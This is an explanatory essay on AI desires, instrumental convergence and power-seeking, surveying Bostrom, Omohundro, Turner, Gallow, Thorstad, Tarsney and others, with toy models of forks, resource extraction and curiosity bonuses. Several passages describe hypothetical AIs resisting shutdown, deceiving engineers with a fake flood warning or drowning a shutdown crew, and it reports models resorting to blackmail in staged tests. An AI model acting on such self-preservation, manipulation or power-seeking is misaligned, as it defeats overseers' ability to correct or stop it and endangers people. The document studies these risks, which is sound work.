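# Whether an AI with its own desires would explore, manipulate people or use violence

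## What does it mean for an AI to have desires of its own?

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the field concerns *misaligned* systems, which have goals or behaviour that their developers did not intend and would reject. One of its oldest questions is what such a system would do if it wanted something its developers had not chosen. It might explore the world, deceive or pressure people to get its way, or hurt them. Philosophers have mostly reasoned from first principles about what any intelligent agent would have reason to do. More recently, researchers have also observed how AI models behave in staged situations. Both groups use "desire" (or "goal", which means the same here) to mean less than it does in everyday speech.

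### Desire without feeling

Someone who wants tea tends to make some. She also tends to find the thought of tea pleasant, to notice its absence, and to keep thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about which of these tendencies is essential to desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes will bring it about. This definition doesn't require any particular feeling. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, traces this way of thinking to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. On this view, an agent's beliefs represent how things are and how it could change them, and its desires draw it towards how things could be.

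That makes the idea easy to apply to machines. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher List (2025) defines a desire as a representation of a target state to achieve, or a ranking of such states, and thinks that many AI systems have desires in this sense. Here, a desire means a lasting tendency to steer towards an outcome even as circumstances change. The last condition matters most. A clockwork toy that walks to the edge of a table has no desire to get there, because a book in its path will stop it. If a machine goes round the book, and then round a second one, we can predict its next move better by assuming that it is trying to reach the edge than from any list of its past movements.

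Systems can steer towards goals to different degrees. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on AI safety, compares a thermostat, a chess engine and a human being. The thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature, the chess engine plans many moves ahead to reach checkmate, and the human chooses goals, revises them and may pursue them for decades. Mathematicians still lack a definition of "goal" precise enough to measure where a given AI falls on that scale.

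Some philosophers would object that persistent steering is not the same as wanting. On their view, a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure, and one of them, Galen Strawson, holds that desire requires consciousness. If he is right, a machine that feels nothing has no desires. The functional definition leaves this dispute open, because predicting behaviour doesn't require settling it. The If Anyone Builds It page *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of a web supplement to a book against building superhuman AI, points out that Deep Blue had no human-like passion for chess. The IBM computer still beat the world champion in 1997.

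A harder objection is that language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, lack desires even in the functional sense. Critics have called them "stochastic parrots" whose output fits their input statistically. The same model may contradict itself when a user rephrases a question, so stable internal states do not seem to guide what it says. List replies that a system trained only to predict text may still develop states that work as beliefs, because an accurate map of the world helps with prediction. Whether language models have developed such states is largely an empirical question. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys philosophical accounts of belief and desire and concludes that a wide range of them allow language agents to have both. The main exceptions are accounts that require a mind's inner workings to resemble a human's.

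*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any such measure shows only how well a formal model fits the system. But scientists accept most unseen things because the models that assume them fit well. List gives the example of gravity, which physicists believe in because assuming it explains what bodies do. This reply holds only where the fit is good, which it sometimes is. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 simple agents to find particular coloured shapes in small mazes. They then put each agent in mazes that held two objects, in 276 different pairings, where nothing in the training settled which object it should go for. One score per object was enough to predict which of the two an agent would reach more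 often, with about 90% accuracy on pairs left out when the scores were fitted. The agents had a rough ranking of objects that nobody had specified. Maze agents are very different from language models, but the method illustrates fairly well what checking for a desire involves.

### Ends, means and intelligence

A man sets his alarm for five because he wants to catch the early ferry, and he wants to catch the ferry because he wants to see his daughter. Seeing her is a *final goal*, something he wants for its own sake. Waking at five and catching the ferry are *instrumental goals*, which he has only because they help achieve another goal. If she calls to say she is coming to him instead, he switches off the alarm but still wants to see her just as much.

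A system with a final goal and some grasp of cause and effect will work out instrumental goals by reasoning, so nobody has to build them in. A developer who approves of the final goal may therefore still be unpleasantly surprised by the means. The stronger thesis of *instrumental convergence* holds that agents with very different final goals will share certain instrumental ones, such as surviving and acquiring resources.

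In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent system would not necessarily settle on sensible goals. He calls this the *orthogonality thesis* because he pictures intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with possible minds nearly anywhere on the graph.

Bostrom argues that intelligence can be combined with almost any goal because he defines it as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and this skill can serve many different goals. One of his examples is a machine that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. It would need the same kind of skill as a machine that wants to cure malaria, and improving its planning would only make it better at counting sand. Bostrom allows a few weak exceptions. A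 very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

If there are moral truths, and anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them, then perhaps a fully rational being would be good. Bostrom replies that his thesis concerns intelligence in a narrow sense, which a being could have without being rational in this fuller sense. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still plan flawlessly.

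This defence works, but the thesis is modest because it covers only which minds are possible, not how likely they are. Bostrom himself notes that giving a very intelligent system a chosen goal might be hard in practice. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Gallow considers it a fair concern that training a system for a task might make it more likely to want that task than any of the countless other things it could want. Sand-counters are therefore possible, but what a real system wants depends on how its makers built and trained it.

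### How a goal gets into a system

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a vast body of text, such as news articles, computer code and arguments on internet forums. This stage, called *pretraining*, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The model can then continue almost any document. Developers refine it partly by training it on examples of good answers and partly by *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, called the *reward*. The score may reflect people's opinions of the answers or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works. The model still only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when developers connect it to software that gives it a memory, a web browser and the use of a computer. A user states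 an objective in ordinary words, the model draws up a plan, and the software carries out the steps and returns the results to the model so that it can adjust.

A goal can enter such a system, or a simpler one, in four ways:

- A developer writes it. The programmers of a chess engine state in code what counts as winning, and the engine searches for moves that lead there.
- An instruction assigns it, as when a user asks an agent to book a flight. The instruction need not come from a person. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and according to *Math for AI safety* it was another AI agent that had supplied the goal.
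- Training instils it unintentionally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.
- The system takes it over from the text it learned from. Predicting a story well means simulating characters who want things. In Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, the company that makes the Claude models proposes that the assistant a user talks to is itself such a character, which later training refines. Its researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think this largely explains why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in staged tests: where safety training had gaps, the models fell back on what they had read about how AIs behave.

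The coin-seeker's goal of reaching a spot on the map and a goal that a model picks up from science fiction are both desires of its own in the plainest sense, since nobody chose them for the system. A goal that a developer writes or a user assigns starts out as theirs, but the system may derive instrumental goals from it that neither of them had in mind. Anthropic also leaves open the possibility that later training gives the underlying model goals separate from those of the character it plays.

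### Does a capable system need desires at all?

A highly intelligent machine might have no desires. Gallow asks why an AI could not play chess, manage someone's finances and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of these things, or anything else. Most technology performs its tasks without desires, except in a loose, metaphorical sense.

Some researchers hope to build an AI without desires of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would estimate how likely a statement is to be true and would pursue no goal in the world. But science also requires actions, such as choosing experiments, looking up data and responding to the results. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) addresses this by separating prediction from action. The part that learns makes predictions and is indifferent to their consequences, while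 separate code, which people can read and audit, controls when the system runs a search or uses a tool. The whole system can then act, but on goals that people can inspect.

If Anyone Builds It argues the other side. To cure ageing, for example, an AI would probably have to notice what it does not know, devise its own experiments and keep going after failures. Companies that train AIs to solve ever harder problems will therefore also train them to persist, whether or not anyone intends it. This argument suggests that persistence is very useful and that training for results will probably produce it. It does not show that capability *requires* desire, because it does not rule out a design like the Scientist AI. If Anyone Builds It also concedes that good intuitions about drugs might be enough to cure Alzheimer's disease.

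In practice the weaker claim may be enough. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, leaves open whether a capable system must be an agent, but expects people to build agents anyway, because a system that carries out complex plans by itself can replace human labour. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise says that economic pressure to reduce human oversight strongly favours autonomy. A predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges, a user could ask the Scientist AI what to do next to reach some goal, do it, report what happened and ask again.

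### Exploration, manipulation and violence

*Exploration* here means acting in ways that yield new knowledge of the world, by looking, asking, probing or experimenting. *Manipulation* means influencing people by deception, pressure or their weaknesses instead of by giving them honest reasons. *Violence* means killing or injuring people, or threatening to. A system may do any of these because it wants to for its own sake, because doing so helps with something else, or merely in passing. Suppose that an AI runs a hydroelectric dam:

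| | Wanted for itself | Used as a means | Caused as a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | It tries odd gate settings because it wants to know how the river behaves. | It tries them to find the setting that generates the most electricity. | It opens the gates in a new order to meet a surge in demand, and its sensors happen to record how the riverbed shifts. |
| Manipulation | It enjoys no other benefit from fooling the townspeople; fooling them is the goal. | It invents a flood warning to keep engineers away from the off switch. | It asks residents to sign away water rights at night, when computing is cheap, and catches them too tired to think. |
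| Violence | It wants people to drown. | It floods the access road to drown the crew coming to switch it off. | It releases water when electricity prices peak, knowing that there are campers on the bank downstream. |

The campers die whichever column they are in, but the column matters to anyone trying to prevent the deaths. An AI that wants people to drown will look for another way if someone locks the gates. An AI that floods the road to keep people away from its off switch has no reason to do so once an easier method works or being switched off no longer interferes with its goal. The AI that sells electricity at the peak has nothing against the campers, but it will keep releasing water as long as its plans give no weight to their lives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* attributes the danger to the pursuit of goals rather than to a fictional villain's malice, and compares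 it to the way humans are unintentionally wiping out many species.

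## Do most desires lead to seeking survival, resources and power?

An AI would have the same reason to block access to its off switch whether it wanted electricity, money or fish, because it couldn't pursue any of them once it was off. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, made this point in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with the example of a chess-playing robot. Unless its makers took special care, he argued, the robot would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things without being programmed to, because it can't win games while it is off and more hardware would let it look more moves ahead.

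Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, counts six such "drives" in Omohundro's paper. A goal-driven system will tend to improve itself, to be rational, to keep its standard of success as it is, to avoid fooling itself about whether it has met that standard, to protect itself, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro expected these tendencies in any such system "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom turned the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence in 2012, with a list of five goals that very different agents would share:

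- survival, because an agent that still exists can go on working towards its final goal;
- an unchanged final goal, because a machine that wants paperclips can foresee that it will make fewer of them if someone alters it to want something else;
- greater intelligence, which improves its plans;
- better technology, which lets it do more with the same materials;
- resources, which nearly every project uses up.

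Tarsney observes that most of these are forms of power, or at any rate ways of getting it.

Exceptions are easy to find. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or develop new technology would delay the milk. Such cases don't refute Bostrom's thesis, which concerns a wide range of goals, not all of them. But defending the thesis requires saying how wide that range is. It also requires an account of what it is to promote a goal, as Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. For example, a year spent earning money improves a writer's chance of finishing a novel compared with a year in prison, but perhaps not compared with a year of writing.

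### A universe made of bits

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model of the claim that most desires lead to seeking resources. The agent scores each separate region of its universe by the region's final state, and wants the highest total. Some actions use up resources and others yield them. The agent is indifferent to a region if its score there is the same whatever happens. Suppose that gathering resources in such a region yields at least as much as it uses, and that the resources gained let the agent score higher elsewhere than it could without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then extracts some resources from the region.

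In their toy example, each region is a row of cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for rubble. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently leaves an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the agent wants 1s in its home row, which starts as four 0s, and is indifferent to a distant row of four 1s. If it leaves the distant row alone, it has to burn two home cells to convert the other two, ending with two 1s. It therefore burns the distant row, which gives it enough energy to convert all four home cells.

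Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that even an agent that cares about a region will take resources from it if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there by its own standards. In this example, the agent gains two 1s at home and loses four in the distant row, so the distant row is safe only if the agent values each 1 there more than half as much as a 1 at home.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find their theorems trivial. The model is useful mainly because it makes the argument's assumptions explicit. In the model, the agent is outside the world it acts on and always finds the best possible plan, which no real system can do. It takes resources by force only when that gains it more than trade would. Most importantly, the theorem applies only to goals that could be better achieved with extra resources. It doesn't apply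 to the milk-fetcher's goal, and the model gives no way to tell how many goals it does apply to.

### Why the open road wins three times in four

To estimate that, we need a way to count goals. For example, an agent at a fork can go left to outcome A, or right to a junction where it can choose B, C or D. We don't know what the agent likes, so we give each outcome a value drawn independently from the same distribution, and the agent heads for the outcome with the highest value. Ignoring ties, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value. Three of the four are on the right, so the agent goes right 75% of the time, even if it doesn't value having options.

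Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a far more general result of this kind. They work with Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, which have a finite number of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward function that gives each state a number. An optimal agent follows the route with the greatest total reward, and may give later rewards less weight. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions. If the rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. The junction has a power of 3/4, because the highest of three such rewards is 3/4 on average.

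The theorem doesn't depend on any particular distribution. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 10, 6, 3 and 0 to A, B, C and D, and in 18 of them the 10 lands on the right. Turner and colleagues use this kind of shuffling to define "most" reward functions. Suppose one action leads to a region containing a relabelled copy of everything another action leads to, and the agent can't reach either region any other way. Then, whatever the starting rewards, at least as many shuffles favour the action with more options as favour the other. Models of this type usually represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, so most shuffles favour staying on.

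An agent is drawn to keeping its options open because it cares about what happens later. An agent that cares only about its next state gains nothing from a junction that leads somewhere good later, so if its preferences are random, it goes left as often as right.

The agents in this theorem are perfect optimisers, which nobody knows how to build. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed that assumption. It calls a decision-maker *retargetable* if changing its settings can change its choices. If every setting that makes it choose left can be matched with three different settings that make it choose right, with no overlap between the matches, then at least three times as many settings make it choose right as left. One example is a decision-maker with a dial numbered from 1 to 6, which chooses a particular option only when the dial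 is at 1. It has essentially no intelligence, yet five of its six settings make it choose something else. Their theorem does not cover a machine that makes the same choice whatever its settings. Turner and Tadepalli expect training methods to become more retargetable as they improve, which is plausible because developers want methods they can aim at many different tasks.

### What the open road costs

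So far the agent has paid nothing to keep its options open. Suppose that it likes each outcome to a degree drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and that the right road costs it 0.3 on the same scale. It now goes right only if the best of B, C and D beats A by more than 0.3. For a cost *c*, the chance of that is 3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4, which comes to about 45% when *c* is 0.3. An agent that usually kept its options open now usually gives them up. Adding outcomes to the right road pushes the figure back up, within limits:

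| Outcomes on the right road | No cost | Cost of 0.1 | Cost of 0.3 | Cost of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 65% | 45% | 27% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 99 | 99% | 89% | 69% | 49% |

With a penalty of 0.3, the figure can never exceed 70%, however many outcomes lie to the right. For example, an agent that values A at 0.8 would need an outcome worth more than 1.1, and no outcome is worth that much.

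Seeking power in the real world takes time, invites resistance and may fail. Gallow says that a billion dollars would help him with his aims, but he isn't trying to make a billion dollars because he values the time it would take more than the money. When people reply that seeking power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligent machine, he answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so their reply assumes something about the machine's desires. This seems only partly right. How much an agent minds losing an hour depends on what it wants, but how many hours a job takes and how likely it is to go wrong depend largely on ability, and a more capable agent could expect both to be lower.

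### Three biases in random desires

For the sake of argument, Gallow accepts that a superintelligent AI would have desires and that we should treat them as random. His model represents these desires by giving a number to each complete way the world could go. The numbers are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to be a given distance above that average as below it. A rational agent with such desires is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. When it has three or more acts to choose from, it is more likely to choose some than others, and Gallow finds three biases in these choices.

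One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act that is sure to lead to one world is worth whatever that world is worth, while an act that might lead to either of two worlds is worth their average. Averages are less often extreme, because a high value and a low one partly cancel out. Acts with a certain outcome are therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration, three acts that leave different amounts to chance have a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being best. The bias may even count against some items on Bostrom's list, such as improving one's own mind, since an agent can't easily foresee what it would then choose to do.

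There is also a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent will choose between two prizes tomorrow, and today it could change its desires so that it will certainly pick the second. If it keeps its desires, it will get whichever prize it likes better, which is the best of two draws instead of a single draw. If all the draws come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better choice two times in three. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes that rationality requires even this. It argues that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so the agent is not failing to take the means to any goal it has. The natural reply is that the agent decides while it still has the old goal, and by the standard of that goal the change looks like a mistake.

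The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later, as at the fork. Gallow argues that this differs from a bias towards survival. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. More possible plans start with playing than with the safe option, so, other things being equal, an agent with random desires that settles on a whole plan at the start will probably play. It may therefore risk its life for the possibility of further choices. Gallow adds that a choice can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, but hardly anyone will pick 500,000,000.

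A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that comparing plans two at a time misses the point. In the commenter's example, an agent can spend a million steps making small changes to the world, or spend the first step improving its technology and make changes ten times as large from then on. If we pick one plan of each kind, either is equally likely to be preferred. Even so, nearly all the best plans might begin with the improvement. The same happens at the fork, where A beats each of B, C and D half the time, yet the right road wins three times in four. Gallow replied that two of the biases he had identified compete here. More plans pass through a step that gains power, but they leave more to chance, and he did not know which effect would win. The commenter then proposed a version without chance and with the same number of actions at every step, so that neither bias would apply.

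Gallow and the commenter disagree because they assume different kinds of desires. Gallow's agent can care about everything that happens, including how it reached an outcome, so his model assigns each complete history its own independent value. If the agent has equally many actions at every step, then every first action leads to equally many histories, and improving technology is no more likely than any other first step to lead to the agent's favourite history. The commenter's agent cares about the state of the world, and large changes can reach states that small ones cannot. Someone who wants a house, for example, mostly cares about the house and would gladly use a crane to build it. If AI systems come to want results in this ordinary way, the commenter has the better model, and technology and resources will be useful for a great many goals. Gallow's model picks desires at random, so it includes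 a vast number that nobody would think to give a machine.

### From useful to catastrophic

An agent that finds power useful may still not seek it, or may seek only a little. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that often share one name. The weakest is that power would help agents with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would pursue it. The strongest is that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad has many uses for money and wants his monthly salary, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even among people who would rob a bank, very few want to rule the world.

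The strongest claim matters because some well-known arguments for catastrophe need it. Thorstad's example is Joseph Carlsmith's argument about AI systems that seek power. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what they could do with power over people, and that there will be strong incentives to build them. He also argues that making such systems safe will be much harder than making misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. Some of the misaligned systems will then seek power over humans in high-impact ways, and this will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power, which he counts as a catastrophe. Instrumental convergence supports the middle of the argument because it is supposed to explain why useful goals so often make power attractive and why a misaligned system would seek it.

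Thorstad replies that slight misalignment is not enough for the argument to work. A system that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but no one needs to fear it. The system would have to put far too little weight on avoiding human disempowerment, or want something else so much that the amount it could realistically get would outweigh the disempowerment.

He also thinks that the theorem of Turner and colleagues supports a different part of the argument. If most agents avoid shutdown, that helps to explain why people could not easily stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the system would try. In the theorem, having power means being well placed to get what one wants, so an agent could seek power in that sense to save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that patient agents would tend to accumulate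 resources at the expense of others.

Carlsmith has a good answer to the comparison with people. Most people don't try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. People have consciences and limited time, and they live under laws among others of roughly equal ability, so grabbing power is seldom worth it for them. We can therefore infer little from their restraint about what an agent would do if it could gain power easily and had no scruples. Thorstad could fairly respond that the question is whether the agent would have scruples. Still, the cheque example shows that an agent's modest behaviour in one situation is weak evidence of modest desires.

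### When power cannot rank the options

Tarsney tries to keep what is right in the idea of convergence while assuming as little as possible. He supposes that every way of shuffling an agent's likings among outcomes is equally probable, that every pattern of likings is possible, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He does not assume that its likings for different outcomes are independent, although the fork relies on that assumption. His agents also face chance events, so they choose between *lotteries*, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome.

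On Tarsney's simplest definition, one option gives more power than another if it makes available all the same lotteries and some extra ones. A random agent is more likely than not to choose the option that gives more power, since it loses nothing and may gain. Tarsney also considers options that let the agent take any lottery it could have had before and shift some probability towards an outcome it likes better. A random agent is virtually certain to choose such an option and will run at least a small risk to get it. These results give some support to the usual lists of what most agents would seek. An agent that survives can always do nothing, which is roughly what a destroyed agent does, so survival adds lotteries without removing any. Money and energy come close to giving an agent the second kind of power, and free information at least removes no lotteries.

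But most real choices add some possibilities and remove others. Tarsney finds looser definitions of power that cover more of these cases, but he also proves that no definition can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents will tend to choose. His proof compares two options. With ten possible outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise any single outcome to a 25% chance, with about 8% for each of the rest. An agent that likes all but one outcome will rule that one out, because this makes a good result certain instead of about 92% likely. An agent that likes only one outcome will raise its chance to 25%, because ruling out another outcome would give it only 11%. So neither option offers more power in a sense that predicts both choices.

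The same difference in temperament changes how often the agent takes the open road at the fork. Suppose the penalty for taking it is still 0.3, but the agent finds each outcome either perfect (1) or worthless (0). If the agent is easy to please, and each outcome has a 90% chance of being perfect, it takes the open road only about 10% of the time, because A is usually good enough. If it is hard to please, and each outcome has only a 10% chance of being perfect, it takes the open road about 24% of the time. With evenly spread likings, it did so 45% of the time. The agent's likings are drawn in the same way for all four outcomes in each case, so assuming that we know nothing about which outcomes it prefers does not determine how often it will accept a penalty to gain power.

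An agent's behaviour is easier to predict if it has a real chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing could be better for an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that always picks the option with the best average result by its own standards. Tarsney shows that *nearly* absolute power is nearly as attractive, so such an agent will be tempted to seek it unless its prospects are already very good or the attempt would mean sacrificing too much. He contrasts this with a world much like ours, where even the most powerful individuals have many rivals and a bid for power can rule out a quiet life. Instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what an AI will do in that world.

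An agent can also gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Agents have reason to fight over power when they want different things and will not give way.

### Are random desires a fair model of a trained system?

Counting arguments depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Let outcome A at the fork be shutdown. Thorstad asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland contains nine states, then nine of the twelve outcomes lie to the left and the agent goes left 75% of the time. Thorstad concludes that defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. Either agents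 really would go to Dreamland, in which case designers can easily remove the danger, or a clever agent would notice that the dreams are all much alike, in which case the number of states was always a poor guide to its behaviour.

The second answer is surely correct, and it also applies to the road on the right. An agent that sees no real difference between B, C and D will treat them as one outcome and go right only half the time. Defenders can reasonably reply that money and computing power make possible outcomes that differ greatly by almost any standard, whereas a dreaming machine builds neither hospitals nor paperclips. But this reply relies on a judgement about what agents are likely to care about, and we can't get that judgement by shuffling rewards.

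Thorstad's deeper objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Suppose that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of shuffling the numbers would make him a criminal. That doesn't mean he is lucky to be decent, because he didn't get his values by shuffling, and trained AI systems don't either. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that a trained system need not pursue the reward its developers used, so counting reward functions is at best an indirect way to count the goals that systems end up with. Tarsney says he has not argued that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he grants that they might reliably have values that discourage them from seeking power. But he also notes that even a 50% chance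 of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

Assuming that an AI's desires are random may also understate the danger. Developers want agents that can run a business or carry a research project through to the end, and money, computing power and uninterrupted operation are useful for these tasks. The milk-fetcher shows that not every desire leads to seeking survival, resources and power, but it is a poor guide to what companies will pay for. So training could make both harmless goals and goals that need resources more common than they would be in a random draw.

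Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) tried to bring the theory closer to real training by considering only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training, rather than every possible goal. According to Clark's summary of their result, an agent that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is mathematical rather than experimental, and it assumes that the agent does learn such a goal.

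Clark's own argument is that if a goal takes time to achieve, being shut down early makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. Any agent that treats its goal as settled therefore has an incentive to avoid shutdown, and the argument doesn't depend on counting goals. An agent that thinks it may have misunderstood its goal, or may be pursuing it badly, could instead welcome an interruption as a useful correction. Even for an agent that treats its goal as settled, Clark accepts that the argument shows only that the incentive exists. It doesn't show how strong the incentive is or whether the agent will act on it.

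Carlsmith argues that a system will by default have reason to seek power if it is already pursuing a bad objective, makes plans, and understands well enough what power would do for it. His argument does not assume random goals either. As an early sign, he cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simple agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The agents learned to take control of blocks and ramps, although they earned no reward for touching them, because the team that controlled these objects tended to win. Carlsmith calls his claim empirical and allows for exceptions. For example, an AI that manages an electricity grid might wrongly send the whole supply to one town but never consider a plan that would give it more control. Training might produce such a blind spot, since developers will penalise any grab for power that they notice. He suspects this would be delicate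 to arrange in a system that fully understands what more control would bring. But he also says this part of his argument is one of the places where its abstractions are most likely to mislead.

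## Would it be curious, and would curiosity make it safe?

An agent that knows more about the results of its choices can usually choose better, whatever it wants. Decision theorists call the expected improvement the *value of information*. Suppose an AI runs a fish farm and wants to raise as many fish as it can. It can stock a pond with a hardy species that will yield 50 tonnes, or with a delicate one that will yield 100 tonnes if the water suits it and nothing if it doesn't. The AI thinks there is a 40% chance that the water is suitable. The delicate species would yield 40 tonnes on average, so the AI picks the hardy one.

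With a water test that is always right, the AI has a 40% chance of a good result, after which it raises 100 tonnes of the delicate species, and a 60% chance of a bad one, after which it raises 50 tonnes of the hardy species. The average is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70 tonnes, which is 20 more than it would get without the test, so the AI should be willing to give up anything less than 20 tonnes for it. A test that is right 80% of the time is worth only 10 tonnes. One that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even after a good result the delicate species would yield just 50 tonnes on average, the same as the hardy species, and the AI would have no reason to change its plan.

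The same calculation applies to an agent that wants money or paperclips, so learning belongs with survival and resources among the goals that very different agents are likely to share. It has similar exceptions, such as an agent that only wants to deliver milk as soon as possible and would be delayed by reading about cows. The calculation also doesn't limit how an agent gets its information. If the only way to test the water were to give it to the villagers downstream and see who fell ill, the AI would count their illness against the test only if it cared about them or about what they might do in return.

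### When it pays to stop exploring

An agent that faces the same choice every day can also learn by trying things. Suppose a fishing boat catches 6 crates a day in a bay its crew knows. An untried bay has a 10% chance of yielding 10 crates every day, and otherwise yields none. If the crew tries the new bay, they lose 6 crates if it is empty, but gain 4 crates that day and every day after if it is good. With *N* days left in the season, the average gain from trying it is 0.1 × 4*N* − 0.9 × 6, or 0.4*N* − 5.4 crates, which is slightly negative with 13 days left and slightly positive with 14.

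Researchers call this the trade-off between *exploring*, which means trying options to find out how good they are, and *exploiting*, which means using the best option found so far. A longer future favours exploring, so an AI that expects to run for centuries has reason to investigate things that a person would sensibly ignore. But it also has reason to stop exploring once it knows which option is best, just as the crew never needs to compare the two bays again after one day in the new one.

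In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the If Anyone Builds It site that supplements their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an extreme example: a superintelligent AI that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might spend its first million years, and one whole galaxy, trying every plausible kind of cheesecake without repeating any. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best kind and never experiment again. A person would find this unbearably dull, but the AI would be getting exactly what it wanted.

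### Paying an agent to be surprised

People often want to know things they have no use for. Someone who reads about black holes on the train doesn't expect to need what she learns. Knowledge is a final goal for her, so she won't stop reading just because it is no longer useful.

Engineers can build something like this into an agent. They have a practical reason to, because ordinary rewards are sometimes too rare to learn from. In a large maze with a single prize, an agent that wanders at random may never find the prize, and until it does, it has no success to repeat. According to Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, early work on this problem added a reward for novelty or surprise. A common version pays the agent for its own prediction errors:

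total reward = task reward + β × ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖²

Before each step, the agent predicts what it will observe next. The term between the double bars is the distance between the prediction and what it observes, and β sets how much this surprise counts compared with the task. The first time the agent walks down a corridor, it predicts badly and gets a large bonus. As the corridor becomes familiar, its predictions improve and the bonus shrinks, so it can get more by going somewhere new.

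Random noise can trap an agent like this, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. Suppose a screen in one room of the maze shows either 0 or 1, each with probability one half. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. Everywhere else, the bonus falls towards zero as the agent learns. If the task gives no reward in the meantime, the agent will end up staying in front of the screen permanently.

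One remedy is to reward the agent for *learning progress*, which is how fast its predictions improve rather than how wrong they are. Molinaro and colleagues describe later systems that choose their own goals on this basis. The agent then gets no reward for watching the screen, because watching it never improves the predictions. But it also gets no reward for a subject it has finished learning, so it will eventually lose interest in anything it can fully understand.

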